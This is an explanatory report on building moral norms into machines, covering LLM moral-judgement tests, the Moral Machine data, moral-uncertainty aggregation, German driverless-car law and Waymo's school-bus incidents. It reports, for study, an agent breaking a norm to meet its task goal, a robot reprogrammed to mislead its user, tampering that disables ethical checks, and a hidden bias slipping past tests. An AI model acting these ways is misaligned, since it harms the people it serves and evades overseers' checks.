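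Haas and colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that most tests show only moral performance, meaning that a model gives acceptable answers. Moral competence means giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by repeating what people usually write about similar dilemmas, but it might then fail when an important detail changes or change its answer because of an irrelevant one.

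Zhu and Lazar cite evidence of the second problem. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026), incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. An unrelated moving story should not affect a judgement about whether a nurse may lie to a patient.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which Lazar also co-wrote, reports a more encouraging result using the same emotional texts. Eight models were asked to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short moral cases, with and without distractions. These included the emotional texts, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists were much the same in meaning when compared numerically.

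The two results are compatible because Shaw and colleagues looked at the models' judgements, while Kilov and colleagues looked at the features the models noticed. A model could list the same facts about the nurse in both versions and still condemn her in only one. A model that consistently listed the wrong features would pass Kilov and colleagues' test. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on cases without distractions.

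### From an answer to an action

In all these tests, a model reads a description in which somebody has already put the facts into words, and then writes a reply. The request usually makes clear that there is a moral problem. A care robot gets camera images and sounds, and has to notice for itself, for example, that a woman who says she is fine is confused. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Rezaei and colleagues, who used first-person videos to test whether models understood what was appropriate in physical and social situations. The best models performed far below human level. Newer models may do better, but the essays they write about dilemmas wouldn't show whether they do.

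Dargasz's robot could still cause harm even when its rules were right. Dargasz trained it in a world where a person permanently blocked the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The robot still had its rule against pushing, but the network meant to recognise the danger had learned to do so only on the left. The robot pushed the person off the right bridge in 438 of 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict between its duties.

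An agent built on a language model could fail in similar ways, or it could recognise the norm and break it because obeying would mean failing at its task. Researchers have to test for this by giving the agent real tools and a goal. A model that can explain why nobody should bully a patient into taking a tablet may still bully patients if told to get every tablet taken by nine o'clock. Before a hospital puts such a model in charge of a care robot, it should test what the robot does when a patient says no.

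## Whose norms should be encoded when people disagree?

A machine's norms come from people, whether designers write them or the machine learns them, and people disagree. Even the ethicists who tested GenEth's principles gave different answers about patients who refuse treatment. One way to choose is to ask as many people as possible and combine their answers.

### The Moral Machine experiment

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website about an automated car whose brakes have failed. Visitors saw two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group and spared the other.

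*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The website varied nine factors. Seven described the victims: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or overweight, of high or low social status, and passengers or pedestrians. The other two were whether the pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

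People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly, so they chose the young roughly three times out of four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also strongly preferred to spare women. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status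 characters more. In poorer countries with weaker institutions, they were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

### What the clicks can show

These respondents were not chosen to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the results are fairly reliable because they match established maps of cultural differences. They add that the respondents probably resemble the Internet users who will buy automated cars first. That makes them a reasonable guide to what buyers will accept, but other people, such as elderly pedestrians, bear some of the risk without buying a car.

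The cases are also much simpler than real accidents. Respondents knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, whereas a car can only estimate probabilities. Because respondents had to pick one of two outcomes, those who thought age should make no difference could not say so directly.

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the trolley problem is the wrong tool for thinking about driverless cars because it misstates the question. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misapply philosophers' thought experiments when they use such dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms. He seems right about validation, since a dilemma without an agreed answer can't show that a program's answer is correct. The objection is weaker against using dilemmas to survey what people think.

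Even if the experiment is treated as a survey, its averages can mislead because they conceal a split in the responses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that 59% of the human comparisons fit a pattern of protecting the vulnerable, while 26% fit a pattern of protecting people of high status.

### A car that consults 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a system that makes such choices itself. It works in four steps:

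1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people.
2. The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men would die, and estimates the weight that each voter gives to each number.
3. It averages the voters' weights, because a car has no time to consult a million separate models.
4. In an emergency, it uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and chooses the one with the highest score.

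The system uses voting only if there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. In 3,000 test cases, the researchers compared its choices with the winners of an election among the voters' individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

This shows that averaging the models loses little, but not that the models represent the voters. Each model is based on only about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out among so many people, which is plausible for random mistakes, but shared prejudices don't cancel out. If most people slightly favour executives over homeless people, the average will too.

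The main objection to voting on ethics is that an opinion can be popular and wrong. The Moral Machine's creators reply, in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, that they don't believe "what is popular is always right". They want to tell policymakers what constituents think. That is a good defence of the survey, but not of programming vehicles to follow its results.

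Averaging can also shut out minorities. Suppose 70% of voters give youth a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1. The average is +0.4, so if nothing else differs, the car spares the younger person every time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines averaging across two groups of voters. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases, and its share shrinks as the groups' views move further apart. Choosing a voter at random for each case would give the minority its proportional share, but few people would want a car to decide whom to hit that way.

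Voting looks better when the voters know the subject and are affected by the result. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible destinations for a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

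### When designers don't know which theory is right

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, given their model of the average voter, the same option would win under all the common voting rules. But the proof applies after the program has merged everybody into one average voter whose preferences vary only at random. If distinct views remain, different rules can produce different winners, so the choice of rule can matter.

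Philosophers have studied this problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, a condition called moral uncertainty. The person gives each theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they think it is to be right. For a machine, the credence can instead represent how much support the theory has in society.

Suppose a woman refuses her heart tablet. Her care robot can accept the refusal, explain the risk and ask again, or call her doctor. Its designers consider three theories, and score each action by how good it is according to each theory:

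| Theory and credence | Accept | Ask again | Call doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to respect her choices (0.40) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Consequentialism (0.35) | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Virtue ethics (0.25) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The simplest method is to follow the most likely theory, so the robot accepts the refusal. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord object that this makes the answer depend on how people count theories. If the designers noticed that their duty-based theory had two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 0.20, consequentialism would become the most likely theory. The robot would then call the doctor, even though nobody had changed their mind about the patient.

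A Borda count uses each theory's whole ranking. An action gets 2 points from a theory that ranks it first, 1 from a theory that ranks it second and 0 from a theory that ranks it third. The program multiplies these points by its credence in each theory and adds the results. Asking again gets 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 points, which is the highest total.

The third method maximises expected choiceworthiness, which works like expected value but uses credences in theories instead of probabilities of outcomes. Calling the doctor scores 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 11.75, so the robot calls the doctor.

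| Method | Accept | Ask again | Call doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Accept |
| Borda count | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 | Ask again |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 4 | 6.65 | 11.75 | Call doctor |

Each row uses the same theories and credences, so the designers make a moral choice when they choose a method. MacAskill and colleagues recommend expected choiceworthiness when the theories' scores are comparable, and a Borda count when the theories only rank actions. Kant's ethics, for example, ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but gives no measure of how much worse.

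Philosophers dispute whether scores from different theories are ever comparable. In the example, the result depends on the 30. If the designers scaled down all the consequentialist scores so that calling the doctor scored less than about 12.5, asking again would win. It is unclear how anyone could determine how many points of health are worth one point of respect. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons often make sense, though they note that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal". *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies these ideas to machines that learn from rewards, considers only theories that supply numbers, for simplicity.

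A Borda count avoids comparing scores, but Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that it seems to turn rankings into quantities, since it treats every step down a ranking as equally large. The result can also change when designers add an option that hardly matters. Suppose the robot could also text the doctor, which every theory ranks just below calling. With four options, a first place is worth 3 points. Calling now gets 1.95 points and asking again gets 1.90, so adding the text option switches the robot's choice to calling the doctor.

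Expected choiceworthiness can let an unlikely theory determine the choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has four residents who have a 50% chance of being at home. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A duty to save anyone in immediate danger, with a credence of 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the scores total −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism, which its designers consider 99% likely, ranks the left room higher.

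Szabo and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted median score, which sends the robot left. In the tablet example, the robot would ask again, because asking again has a median of 6, against 5 for calling the doctor and 0 for accepting. However, if there are only two theories, the median is always the more likely theory's score, so a robot would ignore a theory with a credence of 0.49 even if the action were an atrocity under that theory.

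No method for combining people's moral evaluations seems to avoid every awkward result. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that, once the context of those evaluations is taken into account, a broad class of methods can violate the principle that a group should prefer one action to another if all its members do.

### Law, personal settings and local customs

Designers could avoid combining people's moral opinions by treating democratically enacted law as the common standard. The law can also protect people from popular preferences. For example, Germany's Ethics Commission rejected any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents. The best objection is that the law leaves too much open. It can establish that a competent adult may refuse a pill from a care robot, but it probably doesn't settle whether the robot should ask her a second time.

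Another answer is to let users choose. This works well when the user is the person affected, such as a woman who decides when her robot may telephone her daughter. It works badly for cars, because the owner's choice puts other people at risk. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes the social dilemma that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues identified, in which individual buyers have reason to choose cars other than the ones that would be best for everyone. Suppose a selfish setting lowers the owner's risk by one unit but adds two units in total, spread over everyone else. Each owner gains by choosing it, but if they all do, everyone ends up with one more unit of risk.

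Machines could instead follow local preferences. This would respect cultural differences, and Awad and colleagues point out that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they dislike. But local preferences can be unjust. People favour high-status characters more in unequal countries, so a medical robot that followed local preferences there might treat a chief executive before a homeless patient, adding to the inequality that may have produced the preference.

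Local variation in norms might also affect a machine's choices less than it seems to. Ng and Kasneci (2026) note in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that all the countries in their Moral Machine ranking favour larger groups, the young and people of high status, and differ only in how strongly. A machine that followed each country's majority would therefore make the same choice in all of these countries if the people at risk differed in only one of these ways. National differences would matter when the preferences conflicted, for example if a car had to hit either one child or two old people.

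### Do language models share the public's preferences?

Robots that run on language models may pick up moral preferences from their training without any vote on which preferences they should have. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans and saving more lives, but their choices tended to be more uncompromising. A later test of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found that larger open models made choices closer to people's, but that updates didn't reliably narrow the gap.

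*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with the human averages on all nine factors. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the averages. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

Closeness to these averages shows only that a model's judgements resemble those of the people who visited the website, though Takemoto treats it as evidence of better moral judgement. By this measure, a model that treated executives and homeless people equally would score worse on social status than one that copied the visitors' bias.

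Models can also share people's preferences but exaggerate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models often express almost deterministic preferences where people have more graded ones, and that their judgements depend on the language of the prompt. If 60% of people would help one patient first and 40% would help the other, a robot that always helps the first gives the minority's view no influence.

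Ng and Kasneci tested whether language models adapt to different countries. They asked four fairly old models whom a robot should help first, in scenarios set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico and written in the local language. They then checked whether the models' preferences, such as favouring the young, were strongest in the countries where people hold them most strongly. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human ranking of countries, and 0 would mean no relation. The overall score was 0.086, and only Mistral Large scored much higher, at 0.315.

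A low score isn't always a fault, since a robot that helps the larger group first in every country may be following a sensible rule. More worryingly, GPT-4o changed its rule with the setting. In 9 of 16 tests it always gave a rehabilitation session to a homeless patient rather than a chief executive, but in 14 of 16 it always rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's.

Two models from the same developer can also disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports a correlation of only 0.06 between how two of Google's Gemma models rank Moral Machine characters. If a hospital replaced one such model with the other, it could change which patients its robots help first, even though nobody had decided to make that change.

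## What should an automated car do when every option may harm someone?

Many visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to spare a child by killing an old person. German law forbids automated cars to choose between victims by age. The ban goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Under the commission's rule 8, nobody can program a choice between two lives in a way that is beyond ethical question, but rules 7 and 9 still give programmers some guidance on such choices.

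### Rules 7 and 9

Under Rule 7, cars must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission adds that when no person is at risk, highly developed animals take priority over ordinary property, so a car should hit a fence rather than a dog.

Rule 9 makes four separate points about people:

1. The car must not distinguish between them by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition.
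2. Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
3. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
4. People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

The second and third points seem to conflict. Suppose a car that cannot stop will hit five people unless it swerves and hits one. A program that reduces the number of injuries will swerve only because five is more than one, which looks like offsetting.

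The commission's explanation leaves the conflict unresolved. The commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but thinks it reasonable to demand that the car save as many people as it can when all of them are already in immediate danger. Its members did not fully agree on this demand and asked for more research. It is also unclear whether the demand covers swerving into one person to avoid several, because the one person is in no danger until the car turns.

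### Before anyone knows who will be hurt

The commission defends the third point with its comparison to compulsory vaccination, arguing that a rule can be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. In the example, if you had an equal chance of being any of the six people, your risk of being hit would be five in six if the car stayed on course and one in six if it swerved. Everyone would therefore want it to swerve, including the person it later hits. But the commission accepts the argument only if the program lowers the risk to "every single road user in equal measure".

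In *Autonomous Driving*, the legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2017) discusses a version of this argument by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. She agrees that people may judge a decision made in advance differently from one made in an emergency, but does not think this overcomes a strict moral prohibition. Her example is torture. Letting the police torture suspects might lower everybody's risk of dying in a terrorist attack, but people who think torture is always wrong would still object. The equal-risk argument gives each person a self-interested reason to accept a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule wrongs nobody.

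Von Ungern-Sternberg reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The law already distributes risks of death in advance, through vaccination, waiting lists for donor organs and the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. She thinks such arrangements don't degrade the people they harm as long as they distribute the risk fairly. She concludes that a state may require cars to minimise deaths but doesn't have to. If a car must kill one person or another, she wants it to choose at random, even when one of them is its own passenger.

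### The hijacked aircraft

On 15 February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a law allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft violated the human dignity of the innocent passengers, because the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the court did not object to shooting down the terrorists themselves. The commission thinks lawmakers should respect the judgment, although it acknowledges that lawyers and ethicists dispute it.

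The judgment poses a problem for the equal-risk argument, which seems to support shooting the aircraft down. When parliament passed the law, nobody knew who would be on the aircraft and who on the ground. If shooting it down saved more people than it killed, the law lowered the average person's risk.

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, defends the distinction in the Technical University of Munich interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He says the aircraft contains real, identifiable people, whereas a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. But this compares a pilot who is about to fire with a programmer at a desk. The lawmakers who wrote the law on aircraft didn't know who the victims would be either, and the person in front of a swerving car is as real as the aircraft's passengers.

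A better distinction is that a missile will almost certainly kill everyone on board, while a swerve often creates only a chance of injury. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that a state regulating traffic is protecting people from a danger, as it does with car safety standards, and is not itself killing anyone. But swerving is harder to justify in one respect, because the passengers would probably have died anyway, whereas the person beside the road was safe until the car turned. So the judgment doesn't clearly forbid programming cars to reduce injuries, but it suggests that the victims' anonymity is not enough to justify it.

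### Do cyclists gain as much as passengers?

The commission's condition that everyone must benefit equally is also hard to meet. A hypothetical town has 100 cyclists, who always ride alone, and 500 people who always travel five to a car. Ten times a year, an empty automated car must hit either a cyclist or a full car, and it kills everyone it hits. It is heading for the cyclist in five of these emergencies and for the full car in the other five.

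| Rule | Cyclists killed | Car travellers killed | Each cyclist's risk | Each traveller's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 5 | 25 | 5% | 5% |
| Kill as few as possible | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

No real town is this dangerous, but the example shows how the argument can fail. The two groups start with the same risk. The second rule saves 20 lives a year but doubles the risk to cyclists, so they have no selfish reason to accept it.

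People change roles, and someone who spent half the time in each group would gain as much as they lost. Children and people who can't afford a car have less opportunity to switch. The comparison with vaccination is also weaker for them, since vaccination protects the person who takes the risk, while a cyclist would bear a risk that somebody else's car creates.

A defender of the rule could compare it with human driving instead. The commission would license automated cars only if they caused less harm than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers had ten of these emergencies a year and always stayed on course, while automated cars had only four and always hit the cyclist. Each cyclist's risk would fall from 5% to 4%, and each traveller's from 5% to zero. Everyone would be safer, but travellers would gain more than cyclists. A cyclist could reasonably ask why the automated cars shouldn't stay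 on course too, which would cut each cyclist's risk to 2%.

The fourth point of rule 9 might protect cyclists, depending on who counts as helping to create the risks of traffic. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers two answers. One is that only motor vehicles create the danger and only their occupants enjoy the fast travel, so a car must not deliberately hit a cyclist or pedestrian to save its occupants. The other is that all of society depends on road transport for goods and services, so everyone is involved in creating the risks.

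She finds it more convincing to limit a car's options for the sake of predictability. A legislator could forbid cars to leave the public road space, the carriageway or even their own lane in an emergency. People would then know where they were safe. In the imaginary town, a ban on leaving the lane would lead to the result in the table's first row, where risks are equal and 20 more people die. That is a lot of deaths to accept for predictability, but at least the rule doesn't single out people who travel alone.

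### What German law requires

In 2021, Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. It requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- considers the importance of the different interests at stake if it cannot avoid harming one of them, and gives human life the highest priority, and
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering somebody's life.

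A decree from the transport ministry, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires a car to detect other road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all the interests affected and choose a manoeuvre accordingly. If the car can save its passengers' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must protect those people no less than its passengers. This rules out the policy that a Mercedes executive appeared to announce in 2016.

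The rule about passengers still stands in the decree as amended in May 2026. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service from later that month, lists the requirements on human life and personal characteristics as current law. So far they affect few vehicles. Fully driverless operation is legal only in areas the authorities have approved, and many German cities are running trials in public transport. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for a less advanced system, which drives by itself in some situations but can prompt the driver to take over. In early 2026 both companies announced they would stop offering it because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

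The law leaves out the most disputed part of rule 9. It neither forbids offsetting victims nor requires a car to save the larger group. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the court in rejecting offsetting, but they want legislators to say so clearly. Von Ungern-Sternberg, writing before the Act, argued that human rights law permits a state to require offsetting. Manufacturers can hardly be expected to know what the law requires when specialists disagree about it.

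Kriebitz and colleagues also point out that the Act never defines "personal characteristics". Suppose a car must hit either someone who is crossing illegally or someone who is obeying the law. Breaking a traffic rule is something a person does, unlike being old, so the Act may allow the car to take it into account. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks legislators could permit this, since it would give people a reason to behave responsibly, but she doubts it would work well. Often nobody can tell who was at fault until afterwards, and the offender may be a child or a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a full bus.

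The rule about passengers is also less clear than it looks. In the Technical University of Munich interview, Lütge considers a version of the commission's cliff-road example with one child ahead, and says programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. The commission similarly refused to require people to die for others. But a car that always brakes and never leaves the road puts nearly all the risk on the child. The child's parents could argue that the car protects its passenger first, even if its manufacturer argued that it treats every obstacle alike.

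### Why the trolley problem fits badly

Both the commission and the Moral Machine used versions of the trolley problem. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem, assumed that a bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. She wanted to explain why these cases differ. People now often use the problem to work out what to do, though that was not its purpose.

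The problem also leaves out probabilities, as the Moral Machine's cases do. A car can only estimate whether a pedestrian will jump back or how badly a collision will hurt a passenger. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50% chance of severe brain damage is worse than a 10% chance of death. If death counts as 1 and brain damage as *s*, the expected harm is 0.5*s* in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the risk of brain damage is worse if *s* is above 0.2.

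Giving life the highest priority doesn't settle what the car should do. Taken strictly, that priority would make a car accept a certainty of brain damage to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which nobody would want. Rule 7, taken just as strictly, would make a car destroy a historic building to avoid a tiny chance of bruising someone. Legislators presumably meant something more moderate, but then somebody has to decide how much more a death counts than an injury.

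Probabilities also complicate the ban on using personal characteristics. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites Leonard Evans's finding that if one driver in a crash is 20 and the other 70, the older one is three times as likely to die. Suppose a car must hit one of two otherwise identical cars with these drivers. Hitting the younger driver would minimize the expected harm. The car would be using age only to predict injuries, not to value one life less, but it would still be choosing a victim by age. Section 1e seems to forbid this. If so, the car has to treat the two drivers as equally fragile, even though its designers know the older one is more likely to die.

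Finally, cars distribute risk all the time, not only in the rare disasters that the trolley problem concerns. Kriebitz and colleagues mention the distance a car keeps from cyclists and lorries. When a car overtakes a cyclist as a lorry approaches, any extra room it gives the cyclist brings its passenger closer to the lorry. Usually no one is hurt, so nobody would call this offsetting victims, but over millions of journeys the choice of distance will affect who gets hurt.

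### Two ways to share a risk

A car's trajectory is the path and speed it plans for the next few seconds. To compare trajectories, planning software can estimate each person's expected harm, scoring injuries from 0 for none to 1 for death.

Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the path of a car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane (manoeuvre A) or swerve into a barrier (manoeuvre B).

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Worst individual risk |
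|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 10% × 0.8 = 0.080 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| B: swerve | 2.5% × 0.8 = 0.020 | 14% × 0.5 = 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.070 |

A planner that minimises total harm chooses A, while one that minimises the highest risk to any one person chooses B. Both ignore age and sex and count the cyclist and the passenger equally.

Each principle has an obvious weakness. Minimising the total ignores who bears the harm. If most encounters with cyclists looked like this one, cyclists would carry nearly all the risk, as in the imaginary town. A planner that minimises the worst risk instead ignores how many people are in danger. If the vehicle were a bus with 30 passengers who each faced the passenger's risks in the table, swerving would raise the total from 0.23 to 2.12, but this planner would still swerve.

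The choice can also depend on very small differences in probability. If the cyclist's chance of being hit in manoeuvre A were 11% instead of 10%, the total for A would be 0.093, and the car would choose B under either principle. A car probably could not estimate such probabilities to within one percentage point.

Geisslinger and colleagues have designed a trajectory planner that combines principles of this kind. A simple way to combine the two in the table is to give the total a weight *w* and the worst individual risk a weight of 1 − *w*:

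score = *w* × total + (1 − *w*) × worst individual risk

The planner then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower score. Manoeuvre A scores 0.080 + 0.005*w* and B scores 0.070 + 0.020*w*, so it chooses A only if *w* is more than two-thirds. This method avoids the extremes of either principle, but someone has to choose *w*. The equal-risk argument gives little guidance on that choice because cyclists and passengers would probably want different values.

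The decree also gives no value for weighing one person's risk against another's, though it contains other exact numbers, such as the assumption that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Lütge wants a neutral body to keep a catalogue of scenarios with generally accepted standards and perhaps test cars against it before they go on sale.

Such tests might miss some violations. Suppose a manufacturer secretly programmed its car to count harm to the passenger double. In the example, the total would be 0.090 for A and 0.160 for B, so the car would brake in its lane, as would an impartial car minimising total harm. The decree forbids the biased program but apparently allows the impartial one. To tell them apart, the authorities would have to test many different situations or inspect the program itself. They can inspect it because the decree requires manufacturers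 to give Germany's motor transport authority access to their software and algorithms on request.

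## How reliable are built-in norms, and what makes them fail?

Inspecting a car's program can reveal which norms its makers chose, but not how reliably the car will follow them on the road. There is no single figure for how reliable built-in norms are. Test results range from a robot that succeeded in every run of a simple rescue to AI agents that broke the law in more than half of their runs. Failures have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

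### Two people and one hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested whether a small wheeled robot could stop people from falling into a hole. Other robots of the same type stood in for the people. They could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, which existed only in software.

Twice a second, the rescuing robot simulated about 30 possible moves and estimated how dangerous each would be for itself and for the person. If the person was equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose the safest move for itself. Otherwise it chose the least dangerous move for the person. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with four moves, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

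| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot goes right and bumps into the person, because a slow collision is better for her than the hole.

With one person in danger, the robot succeeded in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With two people in danger, it saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) says there was clearly time to save one of them. In the failed runs, the robot set off towards one person, then recalculated and turned towards the other, losing so much time that it could save neither.

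Each of these choices could be correct under the robot's rule, so a formal proof that it always picks the move with the lowest estimated danger to people could hold in all 14 failed runs. The rule didn't require the robot to stick to a choice. The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But the robot could have picked one person at random and kept going, which would have been better for both people than what it did.

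A camera system tracked everyone's position, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the robot's map, so the perfect score with one person is also no evidence that the robot could have noticed the danger itself.

### Changing one line of code

The ability to predict what will happen to people can also be used against them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots and two buttons, one of which won a reward. One robot played a woman who didn't know which button to press, and the other played her assistant, who did. The assistant predicted from her direction which button she was heading for, then considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button or pointing at either button.

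The researchers ran three versions of the assistant's program, which differed in a single line:

| What the program tries to maximise | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| The woman's reward | Points to the winning button if she is heading for the other one |
| Its own reward | Goes to the winning button itself, whatever she wants |
| The woman's loss | Points to the losing button if she is heading for the winning one |

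Nallur's worry that a typing error could reverse a robot's priorities is therefore realistic. Vanderelst and Winfield worry more about deliberate changes by a dishonest manufacturer, a user with access to the settings or, worst of all, a hacker who gets into a whole fleet of cars. They suggest keeping users out of the settings and encrypting the rules. A robot could also check its rules with a secure server and run without them if the check failed. But a hacker could then remove the robot's ethics just by blocking the connection. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that none of this would stop a determined attacker, and they seriously doubt that safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

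The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The harmful versions worked because the assistant could predict the woman's behaviour, and a driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do even without built-in ethics. The risk also depends on how the ethical layer is designed. The assistant's layer could order actions, so reversing it produced new harmful ones. If a layer can only veto what the planner proposes, a hacker who disables it gets a robot that may still be harmful, but no more so than if it had never had the layer.

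### Waymo cars and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The rule leaves little room for interpretation, and a car that has stopped can obey it by staying still. Even so, Waymo's driverless taxis have had trouble following it for more than a year.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 such incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them happened after Waymo had written to reassure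 the district about software updates.

Waymo finished another update on 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The company refused to suspend service around schools.

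On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children. According to a preliminary report by the national accident investigators (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026), the car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

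Asking a person is a common way to handle doubtful cases, but here the person was wrong about a simple fact. Designers can allow for such mistakes by considering which error is worse. Waiting a minute too long behind a bus does little harm, while passing it could kill a child. The car could therefore have waited until both the remote worker and its cameras indicated that the signals were off. With this rule, a car would occasionally get stuck behind a bus with faulty lights.

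Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people may well be true. But checking it would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as how many violations they committed.

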